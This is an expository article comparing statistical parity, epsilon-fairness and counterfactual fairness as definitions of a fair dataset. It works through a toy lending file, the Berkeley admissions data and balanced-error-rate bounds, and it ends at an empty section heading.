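# Statistical parity, epsilon-fairness and counterfactual fairness as definitions of a fair dataset

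## What a claim that a dataset is fair refers to

In machine learning, a fair dataset is a collection of records about people that satisfies some formal condition on how the records relate to a sensitive attribute such as sex or race. This matters because lenders and employers train models on records of past decisions, and a model tends to reproduce the patterns in those records. Researchers have proposed many such conditions, so calling a dataset "fair" is not very informative unless the condition is named. Three of them concern quite different things. Statistical parity compares how often each group gets the favourable outcome. Epsilon-fairness concerns how accurately one can predict a person's group from the other recorded facts. Counterfactual fairness concerns what would have happened to the same person if they had belonged to the other group.

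The equal-rates idea is the oldest of the three. Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy (2009), in *Building classifiers with independency constraints*, looked for accurate models whose predictions are independent of a given binary attribute. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, defined statistical parity for classifiers (models that sort people into categories) but argued that it is not enough by itself. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, introduced epsilon-fairness, which applies to the data rather than the model. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, used causal models to define fairness. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *FairGAN*, built a neural network that generates synthetic records and listed parity in a dataset, parity in a classifier and epsilon-fairness as separate definitions.

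Dwork et al. and Kusner et al. both define fairness as a property of a model's predictions. To apply either definition to a dataset, one has to replace the prediction with the recorded outcome. This substitution is easy to make without noticing, and the resulting claim is about the recorded outcomes rather than a model's predictions.

### A lending file

Suppose a lender keeps a file on 200 past applicants, with one row per person. Each row records S, X and Y. S is the sensitive attribute, here membership of group 1 or group 0. X is the features, meaning the other recorded facts. A real file would hold income, debts and occupation, but here X is only a postcode, north or south. Y is the recorded outcome, with Y = 1 if the lender approved the loan.

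| Group | Postcode | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S = 1 | north | 90 | 72 | 80% |
| S = 1 | south | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| S = 0 | north | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| S = 0 | south | 90 | 27 | 30% |

A fourth symbol, Ŷ, stands for the output of a model that someone trains on the file.

The original papers use conflicting notation, which can mislead readers. Feldman and colleagues write X for the sensitive attribute, Y for the features and C for the outcome. Kusner and colleagues write A for the sensitive attribute, but Dwork and colleagues use A for the set of possible outcomes and S for the protected group itself. Xu, Zhang and colleagues use S, X and Y as above.

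### Outcomes, features and predictors

"Fair" might describe the recorded outcomes. *Privacy-Preserving Fair Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025) uses the word this way, calling a synthetic dataset fair if both groups have the same probability of the favourable outcome. The lender approved 75 of the 100 applicants in group 1 and 35 of the 100 in group 0, so by this definition the file is unfair, with a gap of 40 percentage points.

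The claim might instead be about how well the recorded features predict a person's group. Guessing "group 1" for every northern postcode and "group 0" for every southern one is correct for 180 of the 200 people. This accuracy doesn't depend on the Y column. If the lender had approved everybody, outcomes would be equal across the groups, and postcode would still predict group just as accurately.

A claim that a dataset is fair might also describe the predictors that other people will train on it. Suppose a simple model approves an applicant whenever the past approval rate in their postcode was above one half. It approves everyone in the north and no one in the south, so it approves 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0. The gap in the predictions is 80 points, twice the gap in the records, even though the model never uses S.

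Xu, Zhang and colleagues describe a naive repair that makes a dataset look fair in some of these senses but not others. It fills in the S column at random and leaves X and Y unchanged. In the lending file, this brings the approval rate in each labelled group to about 55%, the rate for the whole file, so the outcomes look fair. The features look fair too, since postcode cannot predict a randomly assigned group. But the repair changes only the group labels used to measure fairness. A model trained on the repaired file learns the same link from postcode to approval as before, and it still approves 90% of applicants in one real group and 10% in the other.

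*Faces of Fairness* (2025), on datasets of facial expressions, points out that a biased dataset does not always produce a biased model, for instance if the developer reweights the examples during training. It also notes that a model's architecture or training process can introduce bias. It concludes that scores for datasets and scores for models cannot replace one another.

### Independence and conditional independence

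Two quantities are independent when learning one tells you nothing about the other. For S and Y this means

P(Y = 1 | S = 1) = P(Y = 1 | S = 0),

where the bar reads "given". The shorthand is Y ⊥ S. In the lending file the left side is 0.75 and the right side 0.35, so independence fails.

Conditional independence means that Y and S are independent among people who share some third characteristic X, written Y ⊥ S | X. Here X is the applicant's region. The lender approved 80% of northern applicants and 30% of southern applicants in each group, so Y and S are independent given X. They are far from independent overall, but only because the two groups are split differently between north and south.

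Y ⊥ S can also hold when the lender treats the groups differently within each postcode, so neither condition implies the other. Suppose each group splits evenly between a north and a south postcode, and the lender approves 70% of group 1 and 30% of group 0 in the north, but 30% of group 1 and 70% of group 0 in the south. Each group then has an overall approval rate of 50%, so Y ⊥ S holds.

Something like the lending pattern appears in real data. Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker (2025), in *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness*, analysed records of US law students, with passing the bar exam as the outcome. The average probability of passing, given the recorded features, was 0.192 higher for white students than for the others. They also estimated the conditional mutual information, which measures how much association between group and outcome remains once the features are known and is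 zero only under conditional independence. Despite the gap in pass probabilities, this estimate was only 0.0001, with a confidence interval that included zero. They warn that such intervals are unreliable near zero, so the result does not prove conditional independence.

Whether such a dataset is fair depends on whether the features are an acceptable reason for the difference, which probability theory cannot determine. Some methods make this judgement an explicit input. *Structure Selection for Fairness-Constrained Differentially Private Data Synthesis* (2026) has the user sort the columns into admissible and inadmissible ones, then generates data in which the outcome is independent of S given the admissible columns. The lending file meets this condition exactly if postcode is admissible; otherwise, its 40-point gap still needs a justification.

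### The sample and the population

The probabilities so far were frequencies in a file of 200 rows. They could also refer to the larger population the rows came from, and a dataset can be fair under one interpretation but not the other.

A small sample can differ widely from the population it was drawn from. If a lender approves exactly half of each group in a population, and ten applicants are drawn at random from each, the two groups' approval rates will match exactly in only about 18% of such samples. In about half of them, the rates will differ by 20 percentage points or more. A test that requires equal rates in the sample would therefore call this lender unfair about 82% of the time, and by chance it could pass a lender whose approval rates do differ in the population.

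Feldman and colleagues take the first reading. They compute probabilities from the dataset at hand and state that they use no wider sample universe and no test of statistical significance. Rudoler and colleagues take the second reading, treating data fairness as a property of the process that generates the data. A file gives only an estimate of that property, with a margin of error. From Adult, a widely used set of US income records, they estimate that the gap between men and women in the probability of earning over $50,000 is 0.180, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.170 to 0.191. The lending file is much smaller, and if its 200 rows were a random draw, the 95% interval for its 40-point gap would run from roughly 27 to 53 points.

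Other things being equal, statistics about a smaller group carry more error. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) notes this in its discussion of why synthetic data can represent some groups worse than others. The paper also observes that earlier work on fair synthetic data deliberately learns a distribution that differs from the real one, with independences that the real data lack. A claim that a repaired dataset is fair is likewise a claim about the altered distribution, although new applicants still come from the original one.

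### Causal graphs and structural equations

Frequencies, even population frequencies, do not say what produced them. A causal graph adds that information by drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect. For the lending file a plausible graph has two arrows:

S → X → Y

Group membership influences where a person lives, and where they live influences whether the lender approves them. In one of their examples, Kusner and colleagues let location depend on race because housing has historically been segregated.

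Structural equations spell out what each arrow does. Let U₁ and U₂ be random numbers between 0 and 1, independent of S and of each other. They are the background variables and stand for everything the file leaves out, such as family ties, rents or the loan officer's mood. Then:

- X = north if U₁ is below 0.9 (for people in group 1) or below 0.1 (for people in group 0); otherwise X = south.
- Y = 1 if U₂ is below 0.8 (for people in the north) or below 0.3 (for people in the south); otherwise Y = 0.

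Running these equations for 100 people in each group produces, on average, the table above. Approval and group are independent once the postcode is known because S does not appear in the second equation. Unlike the table, the equations also specify the direction of causation. Moving someone north would raise their chance of approval, but approving them would not change where they live.

No amount of data of this kind can determine the arrows in the causal graph. The same 200 rows could also arise if some earlier circumstance shaped both a person's group and their postcode, and neither affected the other. Someone has to supply the graph from outside knowledge, and Kusner and colleagues call specifying the equations a strong assumption.

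### Deleting the sensitive column

Deleting S, the obvious way to try to make a dataset fair, changes nothing in the lending example, because the model that approved 90% of one group and 10% of the other used only the postcode. That model already met the definition called fairness through unawareness, under which an algorithm is fair as long as it does not explicitly use the sensitive attribute.

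Dwork and colleagues use the term redundant encoding for the problem that other columns, alone or together, contain the same information as the deleted one. Their best-known example is redlining, which means denying financial services to neighbourhoods because of who lives there. A redundant encoding need not cover a whole group. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, gives the example of a yes-or-no feature that is "no" for every non-member and "yes" for only a few members. On average, the feature reveals little about group membership, but a "yes" identifies those few members with certainty, and a flexible model can single them out.

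US law generally bars creditors from collecting race outside mortgage lending, so regulators who want to check for discrimination have to estimate it. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) describe the standard method, which combines a person's surname with the racial make-up of their neighbourhood. A file with no race column therefore often still holds what an auditor needs to guess race. The guess is imperfect because the method assumes that surname and address are independent among people of the same race, and relatives who share a surname and live near each other violate that assumption. An auditor with the true race column would not need to guess. So deleting S leaves the 75-to-35 gap in place and makes it harder to measure.

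One could also delete the postcode, but it is hard to know where to stop. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) notes that income, credit score and debt all correlate with race, and that lenders routinely use them because they predict repayment. Deleting every column that correlates with S may leave little to predict with.

Removing race from a dataset can even do harm. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer in a world where aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive or likely to have accidents than anyone else. An insurer that knows only the car's colour overcharges them. An insurer that also knows their race can use a linear model to correct for the group's preference for red and isolate how much car colour indicates aggression.

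### The relation each definition restricts

Statistical parity restricts the relation between S and Y. The lending file fails it, with rates of 75% and 35% for the two groups, whatever the X column contains. Epsilon-fairness restricts the relation between S and X. The file does badly on it regardless of the lender's decisions, because the postcode predicts an applicant's group correctly nine times in ten. Counterfactual fairness restricts the causal effect of S. The file fails under the graph S → X → Y, because a change of group would have put some applicants in a different postcode and so changed their chance of a loan. The same 200 rows would pass under a graph in which S causes neither X nor Y.

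## Statistical parity: equal outcome rates across groups

A dataset satisfies statistical parity when the favourable outcome is equally common in every group. For two groups, Xu and Zhang write the condition as

P(Y = 1 | S = 1) = P(Y = 1 | S = 0).

This is the independence condition Y ⊥ S, which the lending file failed.

Parity for a predictor has the same form, with the model's output in place of the record:

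P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0).

Many papers on statistical parity, including several of those below, define only the predictor version.

### The gap and the ratio

Suppose a lender approved 300 of 500 past applicants in group 1 and 200 of 500 in group 0. The approval rates are 60% and 40%, so the parity gap, which is the difference between them, is 0.20. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, chose this measure partly because the usual statistical test for comparing two proportions uses the same difference. They grant that one could argue equally well for a ratio.

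The ratio here is 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. Its use comes from US employment law. In Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that hired on the basis of intelligence tests and high school diplomas. Both were largely correlated with race, and the Court held that the practice's effect could make it illegal even if the company never explicitly considered race. In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's *Uniform guidelines on employee selection procedures*, which contain the 80 percent rule. Under this rule, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, 2024).

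The rule has exceptions. A smaller difference can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on only a few people. An employer who hired 3 of 5 applicants from one group and 2 of 5 from the other would also have a ratio of 0.67, but the agencies could reasonably ignore it. Feldman and colleagues drop these exceptions and say that a dataset has disparate impact whenever the ratio is 0.8 or less.

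The gap and the ratio can rank datasets differently. Approval rates of 10% and 5% give a gap of 5 points and a ratio of 0.5. Rates of 90% and 75% give a larger gap of 15 points, but their ratio of 0.83 passes the 80 percent rule. The ratio also depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals. In the second dataset, the refusal rates are 10% and 25%, which give a ratio of 0.4, but the gap is still 15 points.

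With more than two groups, one has to decide which comparisons matter. Feldman and colleagues compare each group with a single majority group. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025), in *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*, use two measures that need no reference group:

- the largest gap between any two groups, max |P(Y = 1 | S = a) − P(Y = 1 | S = b)|;
- the largest relative deviation from the overall rate, max |P(Y = 1 | S = a) / P(Y = 1) − 1|.

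For three groups of equal size with approval rates of 60%, 40% and 35%, the overall rate is 45%. The first measure is 0.25 and the second is 0.33, because the 60% group is a third above the overall rate. Both are zero exactly when all groups have the same rate.

### Reweighing and relabelling

Kamiran and Calders describe a way to repair a dataset without changing any entry in it. Each row gets the weight

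P(s) P(y) / P(s, y),

which is the share of rows that would have this group and outcome if the two were independent, divided by the share that actually do. In the file of 1,000, half the applicants are in group 1 and the lender approved half of all applicants, so independence would put 25% of the rows in each cell. Approved members of group 1 make up 30%, so each gets a weight of 0.25/0.30, or 0.83.

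| Group | Outcome | Applicants | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S = 1 | approved | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
| S = 1 | refused | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| S = 0 | approved | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| S = 0 | refused | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |

Both groups now have a weighted approval rate of 50%. The gap is 0 and the ratio is 1.

Each row now also has a postcode. In group 1, 400 applicants live in the north and 100 in the south; in group 0, 200 live in the north and 300 in the south. The lender approved 70% of northerners and 20% of southerners in each group, which gives the same 300 and 200 approvals. Reweighing doesn't change the postcodes, and the approval rate in the weighted data is still about 67% in the north and 23% in the south. A model that approves applicants from any postcode with a rate above one half will therefore approve everyone in the north and nobody in the south. It will approve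 80% of group 1 and 40% of group 0, a gap of 40 points, even though the weighted dataset it was trained on has a gap of zero.

People usually repair data hoping that a model trained on it will at least be fairer than one trained on the original. Kamiran and Calders tested this on the Adult income records, repairing only the training data and measuring the models on unaltered data. A decision tree trained on the original records had a gap of 16.5 points between men and women. When they balanced the training data with a related method, which duplicates or removes borderline rows instead of weighting them, the gap fell to 3.3 points.

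Ghoukasian and Asoodeh prove that less unequal data leads to a less unequal model, but only under strict conditions. The two datasets must have the same group shares, and the two models must be equally accurate. Each model must also approve the same overall share of people as were approved in its data. No other model that meets this condition may be more accurate without having a wider gap, or have a narrower gap without being less accurate. The theorem doesn't cover the postcode model, because it approves 60% of applicants and the lender approved 50%.

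Relabelling, which Kamiran and Calders call massaging, changes the recorded outcomes. It turns some refusals in the disadvantaged group into approvals and the same number of approvals in the other group into refusals, so the overall approval rate stays the same. In the file of 1,000, each pair of changes narrows the gap by 1/500 + 1/500, or 0.004, so 50 pairs close it. A model trained on the file scores everyone's chance of approval, and the method then approves the highest-scoring refused members of group 0 and refuses the lowest-scoring approved members of group 1. Changing these borderline cases should reduce accuracy the least. Kamiran and Calders call the approach rather intrusive, since the file no longer records what the lender decided.

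### Choosing the wrong individuals

Statistical parity depends only on the share of each group that gets the favourable outcome, and Dwork and colleagues argue that this leaves room for treatment that is plainly unfair to individuals. In one of their examples, which involves no ill will, the most talented students in one group tend to study engineering, while those in the other tend to go into finance. An employer who doesn't know this and recruits only from finance could hire equally from both groups and still miss the best people in the first group.

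In the other example, a decision-maker deliberately chooses unqualified members of a group to build a case against the group later. Suppose 250 people in each group of the lending file would repay a loan. The lender approves exactly those 250 in group 1 but picks 250 members of group 0 at random, of whom about 125 would repay. Parity holds exactly. A year later, about half of group 0's borrowers have defaulted and none of group 1's have, so the lender's new records seem to justify refusing group 0. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) notes that this gaming is possible under several fairness definitions but particularly easy under parity.

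Dwork and colleagues reply by adding a condition to parity. They assume a distance between 0 and 1 that measures how different two people are for the task at hand. Within each group, two people's chances of approval may differ by no more than the distance between them. The method matches each member of the protected group with a mix of people from the other group, keeping the total distance small, and gives that member the average treatment of their matches. They prove that the result satisfies parity, up to a chosen tolerance, and treats similar people similarly within each group. This would rule out the lottery in group 0 if the distance reflects ability to repay and the people matched with good borrowers are also good borrowers. But someone has to supply the distance, and Dwork and colleagues say that justifying access to one is among the most challenging parts of their framework.

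*Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022) proposes choosing the most useful decisions among those that satisfy parity, which doesn't require a distance measure. In group 0, this would mean selecting the people who are likely to repay instead of selecting at random. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) points out that adjusting predictions to reach parity can cause similar people to be treated differently, so it adds similar treatment as a further constraint.

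I think the weak point of this second reply is its dependence on the recorded outcomes.

Measuring usefulness requires labels that record who deserved approval, but *Machine learning fairness notions* recommends parity for cases where flawed or biased measurement makes those labels untrustworthy. If the labels understate the merits of some members of group 0, the selection that scores as most useful will pass over those people. Relabelling has the same problem, because the model that ranks the borderline cases learns from the original decisions.

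### Unequal treatment of subgroups

Equal rates for two large groups can also hide very unequal rates within them. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a population split evenly by race and sex, and a classifier that approves only black men and white women. It approves half of all men, half of all women, half of black people and half of white people, but rejects every black woman and every white man.

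If a lender's records followed this pattern, reweighing by sex would change nothing, because outcome and sex are already independent and every weight equals 1. Reweighing by race and sex together would also fail, because the file has no approved black women whose weight could be raised. The problem also occurs in less extreme cases. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that common methods, including reweighting, often satisfy fairness constraints for single attributes while substantially violating them for combinations.

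Kearns and colleagues respond by requiring approximate parity across a large, specified class of subgroups. For each subgroup, they multiply its share of the population by the difference between its approval rate and the overall rate, and the product must stay below a chosen limit. For black women in the example, the product is 1/4 × 1/2, or 0.125. This weighting keeps very small subgroups from dominating the test.

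The class of subgroups cannot include every possible group, because the people a lender refused also form a group, with an approval rate of zero. Even a sensible class can be very large. For example, 18 yes-or-no attributes define 262,144 combinations. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding violations is computationally hard in the worst case, even for simple classes, although standard learning algorithms can often find them in practice.

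### The Berkeley admissions data

In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, received 12,763 applications for graduate study. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) reports that the university admitted about 44.2% of the men and 34.6% of the women. The gap is 9.6 percentage points, and the women's rate is 0.78 times the men's, just short of four fifths.

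The picture changes when one looks at individual departments. DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions* gives figures for the six largest, to which 2,691 men and 1,835 women applied. The first two columns of percentages show how each sex's applications were spread across the departments:

| Department | Share of the men's applications | Share of the women's applications | Men's admission rate | Women's admission rate |
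|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31% | 6% | 62% | 82% |
| B | 21% | 1% | 63% | 68% |
| C | 12% | 32% | 37% | 34% |
| D | 15% | 20% | 33% | 35% |
| E | 7% | 21% | 28% | 24% |
| F | 14% | 19% | 6% | 7% |

Across these six departments, the combined admission rates were about 45% for men and 30% for women, yet women had the higher rate in four of them. The combined rates favored men because about half of the men, but only 7% of the women, applied to A or B, which admitted most of their applicants. To remove this difference, University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* weights each department by its total number of applicants and uses the same weights for both sexes. The rates become 39% for men and 43% for women. These data are an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within its parts.

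Conditional fairness is a response to such cases. It requires equal rates only among people who share certain factors F that someone has judged legitimate, such as choice of department:

P(Y = 1 | S = 1, F = f) = P(Y = 1 | S = 0, F = f) for every value f.

*Algorithmic Decision Making with Conditional Fairness* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) defines conditional fairness for predictors. The version here replaces the prediction with the recorded outcome. If F is empty, the condition is ordinary statistical parity. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) calls the same idea conditional statistical parity.

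Xu, Cui and colleagues measure violations by averaging the absolute gap at each value of F, weighted by the number of people with that value. For the six departments, this average is about 6.4 points, compared with an overall gap of 14. Nearly two thirds of the 6.4 comes from department A, where the difference favoured women.

### Which factors are legitimate

Xu, Cui and colleagues let the decision-makers or their inspectors choose the legitimate factors. This flexibility is useful, but whether a dataset counts as fair can depend on their choice. Treating department as legitimate does not hold the university responsible for whatever led women to apply to the more selective departments. The original 1975 analysis attributed the overall disparity to wider social biases and found no pattern of discrimination by the admissions committees. Someone who thinks the university should help to correct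 those biases could accept every number in the table and still refuse to treat department as a legitimate factor.

A factor can also stand in for the sensitive attribute. *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) warns that conditioning on good proxies can permit discrimination against the groups that need protection. In the extreme case, all of group 1 lives in the north and all of group 0 in the south, so no postcode contains both groups. If postcode counts as a legitimate factor, the lender could then refuse everyone in the south without violating the condition.

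Even if everyone agrees that department is a legitimate factor, equal admission rates within departments don't prove equal treatment. The statistician William Kruskal objected to the original analysis because something unrecorded might affect both where people apply and whether they get in. Suppose weaker female students tend to avoid one department, so that 80 of its 100 female applicants are strong, compared with 50 of its 100 male applicants. The department admits all 50 strong men but only 50 of the 80 strong women. Both admission rates are 50%, but a strong woman is less likely to get in than a strong man.

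Bhadane and colleagues re-analysed the six-department data while allowing for hidden causes of this kind. They asked whether the data could have arisen without any direct effect of sex on admission. If there was none, then under their assumptions the following must hold for each department d:

max over s of P(d, admitted | s) + max over s of P(d, rejected | s) ≤ 1.

Here s is the applicant's sex, and each probability is the share of all applicants of that sex who applied to d and got that result. The inequality held in all one million draws from the statistical model fitted to the data. This does not show that Berkeley was fair, because the data fit some causal models with a direct effect of sex as well as some without one. Bhadane and colleagues conclude that the question cannot be decided from the available records.

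The inequality is very easy to satisfy here. Department C has the largest combined share of applicants, with 12% of the men and 32% of the women. If every department had admitted every man who applied and no women, the left side would have reached only 0.44.

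## Epsilon-fairness: how well the features predict the sensitive attribute

A dataset does well on epsilon-fairness if nobody can tell from people's features which group they belong to.

Feldman and colleagues motivate the definition with a story. Alice runs an algorithm that makes decisions, such as whom to hire. The law forbids her to use S, and she claims to use only X. Bob has to check whether her decisions could have disparate impact, but he can inspect only the data, not the algorithm. If he can't predict S from X, then an algorithm that uses only X can't treat the groups very differently. Bob doesn't need to know Alice's intentions, because using a proxy for S has the same effect as using S.

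### The balanced error rate

Bob needs a way to measure how well he can predict S. Ordinary accuracy is misleading when one group is much larger. If 950 of 1,000 applicants belong to group 1, guessing "group 1" for everyone is correct 95% of the time without using the features at all. The balanced error rate (BER) avoids this problem by averaging the error rates in the two groups. For a classifier f that guesses S from X,

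BER(f) = ½ [P(f(X) = 0 | S = 1) + P(f(X) = 1 | S = 0)].

Guessing "group 1" for everyone is never wrong about group 1 and always wrong about group 0, so its balanced error rate (BER) is 1/2. In the lending file of 200 applicants, guessing "group 1" for applicants from the north and "group 0" for those from the south is wrong for 10% of each group, so its BER is 0.10.

Feldman and colleagues call a dataset ε-fair if BER(f) > ε for every classifier f. A dataset that meets this condition for a larger ε is therefore fairer. The lending file is ε-fair only for ε below 0.10.

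The name can be confusing because other papers use "ε-fair" for a tolerance, where a smaller ε is fairer. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) uses it for classifiers with a parity gap of at most ε. In *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (2025), an ε-fair predictor keeps a fraction ε of the original predictor's unfairness. A value of 0.05 would be good under either definition, but a dataset that is only 0.05-fair in the original sense could reveal almost everyone's group. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) uses the clearer name "ε-BER fairness".

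### Total variation and the limit on the parity gap

One can work out the lowest BER that any classifier could achieve. Let A be the set of feature values for which f guesses "group 1". Then

BER(f) = ½ − ½ [P(X ∈ A | S = 1) − P(X ∈ A | S = 0)].

The BER is lowest when the difference in brackets is largest. The largest difference in probability that two distributions give to the same event is, by definition, the total variation distance between them. Writing d for the distance between the two groups' feature distributions,

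lowest BER = (1 − d)/2.

del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, prove this for any number of numerical features. The best classifier guesses "group 1" for exactly those feature values that are more common in group 1. In the lending file, the north holds 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0. So d is 0.8, and no classifier can do better than the BER of 0.10 already found.

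The same reasoning limits the parity gap of any predictor that uses X alone. Such a predictor also picks out a set A of feature values, although it selects people for a loan or a job instead of guessing their group. Its parity gap is P(X ∈ A | S = 1) − P(X ∈ A | S = 0), which can't exceed d. Rearranging the formula for the lowest BER gives

parity gap ≤ 1 − 2 × (lowest BER).

A predictor that makes some decisions at random is a mixture of such sets, so the same limit applies to it. *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) proves the bound and shows that some predictor always reaches it. In the lending file the limit is 80 points, and the model that approves everyone in the north and nobody in the south has that gap. If the lowest BER were 0.45, no predictor could have a gap above 10 points.

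This limit applies whatever the predictor is trying to predict, even if its developer wants to discriminate. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) uses it to train models that transform data. An adversary tries to guess S from the transformed features, and the best adversary's score limits the gap of every later classifier. McNamara and colleagues suggest that a credit bureau could clean the data, a bank could train on it, and a government authority could check the bureau's guarantee. The bureau wouldn't need to see the bank's records of who repaid. But the guarantee would no longer hold if the bank added columns to the cleaned data, since these might reveal S.

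### Problems with the literal definition

A constant guess always has a BER of exactly 1/2, so no dataset can be 1/2-fair under the strict inequality. But Feldman and colleagues describe their fully repaired data as fair for ε = 1/2, and at one point as "1-fair". Changing "greater than" to "at least" would allow the first description but not the second. Reporting the lowest BER itself is simpler. It is 1/2 when the features carry no information about S.

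With two groups, a BER above 1/2 does not mean that the data protect people better. *Fair mapping* (Gambs, 2022) points out that a classifier with a BER of 1 is always wrong, so reversing its guesses identifies everyone correctly. With k groups, the BER is the average of k error rates, and random guessing gives (k − 1)/k, or 2/3 for three groups. A three-group classifier with a BER of 1 might always mistake group 1 for group 2, group 2 for group 3 and group 3 for group 1, and anyone who noticed the pattern could recover every person's group.

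A more serious problem is that the definition allows any classifier and estimates the probabilities from the dataset itself. Suppose the lender's file listed each applicant's exact income and date of birth instead of a postcode, and no two applicants shared both. A classifier could memorise the table and achieve a BER of 0 by looking up each person's group. This would work even if the features were random numbers unrelated to S. Read literally, the definition would count almost any detailed dataset as completely unfair. Restricting the classifiers or applying the definition to the population the rows came from would avoid this.

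Restricting the classifiers makes the test practical, but it may make the data look fairer than they are. A classifier limited to straight boundaries will miss a pattern that a more flexible one would find. McNamara and colleagues note that someone who cares only about accurate predictions may have an incentive to test with a weak classifier. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) cites several studies in which methods that trained against an adversary often greatly overestimated the fairness of their data.

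If the definition is applied to the population, a classifier can't achieve a low BER by memorisation, because it has to work on people it hasn't seen. But then nobody can calculate the lowest BER directly. Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020), in *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, study data transformed to hide S. They prove that if the transformation keeps distinct feature values distinct, there are populations in which the features determine S completely but no auditor working from a finite sample can detect this. They therefore add random noise to the transformed features, which makes nearby values hard to tell apart. The error in the auditor's estimate then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

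Jovanović and colleagues instead use a decision tree to sort people into a limited number of cells and give everyone in a cell the same features. An auditor can then count the members of each group in each cell and calculate, with a margin of error, how well anyone could guess S. The lending file has only two cells, north and south. If its 200 rows were a random draw, a 95% interval for the BER of the north–south guess would run from about 0.06 to 0.14, so a cautious auditor would allow for a parity gap of up to 88 points rather than 80.

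### The outcome plays no part

Feldman and colleagues include the outcome Y in their definition of a dataset, but the condition for epsilon-fairness doesn't use it. Suppose half of each group lives in the north, and the lender approved everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0. Postcode then doesn't help predict group, so the lowest BER is 1/2, the best possible value, even though the recorded parity gap is 100 points, the worst possible. A model trained on postcode alone couldn't reproduce this gap, because postcode doesn't distinguish the groups. The lowest BER indicates what later predictors could do with the features, but doesn't measure how the lender treated past applicants.

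Epsilon-fairness is useful when the outcome of interest isn't known yet. The same check covers a loan model and an insurance model, as long as both use only the features that were checked.

When measuring the BER, Gambs lets the classifier use the recorded outcome as well as the other features. In the example above, the classifier could then identify everyone's group from the approvals, so the lowest BER would be 0 instead of 1/2. BER figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable, even for the same dataset.

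### The link to the 80 percent rule

Feldman and colleagues wanted a test connected to the 80 percent rule. Let a predictor select a share β of the disadvantaged group, here group 0, and a share π of group 1. Now use the predictor to guess people's groups, by guessing "group 1" for everyone it selects and "group 0" for everyone else. It is wrong about a share β of group 0 and a share 1 − π of group 1, so

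BER = (β + 1 − π)/2.

The predictor has disparate impact if β/π ≤ 0.8, which is the same as π ≥ 1.25β. Putting this into the formula gives

BER ≤ (β + 1 − 1.25β)/2 = 1/2 − β/8.

Each step also works in reverse, so a predictor that selects a share β of group 0 has disparate impact exactly when its BER as a guess of S is at most 1/2 − β/8. For example, a predictor that selects 40% of group 0 has disparate impact when it selects at least 50% of group 1, which corresponds to a BER of at most 0.45. del Barrio and colleagues extend the result to any required ratio τ, with the threshold 1/2 − (β/2)(1/τ − 1). In the same example, a stricter 90% rule (τ = 0.9) raises the threshold from 0.45 to about 0.478.

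Bob can use this to certify a dataset by estimating β from the data and looking for the classifier that predicts S with the lowest BER. Suppose β is 0.4 and the lowest BER is above 0.45. Then no predictor using X alone can select 40% of group 0 and have disparate impact, because such a predictor would also predict S with a BER of 0.45 or less. The certificate also covers predictors that select more than 40% of group 0, since the threshold falls as β rises. The lending file has a β of 0.35, which gives a threshold of about 0.456. Its lowest BER is 0.10, far below the threshold, so it is not certified.

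In practice Bob can't be sure that he has found the best classifier. Feldman and colleagues use a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes, and weight the groups equally. Minimising the BER exactly is computationally hard, so they minimise an easier approximation. The BER they find may be higher than the lowest possible one, so the certificate could be wrong. They point out that better classifiers make discrimination easier to detect and to commit.

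Feldman and colleagues state their theorem as an equivalence for whole datasets, but one direction can fail in that form. Suppose 10% of group 0 have a feature that nobody in group 1 has, and the groups are otherwise identical. Guessing "group 0" for people with the feature and "group 1" for everyone else gives a BER of 0.45. With β at 0.4, the theorem implies that some predictor has disparate impact against group 0. But a predictor disadvantages group 0 most by refusing only the people with that feature, which gives a ratio of 0.9. The reverse direction holds only if β is group 0's selection rate under the classifier that guesses S, which is 90% here. Certificates rely on the other direction, so they are unaffected, but Bob will sometimes refuse to certify a dataset that could not have produced disparate impact.

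### Predictors that select fewer people

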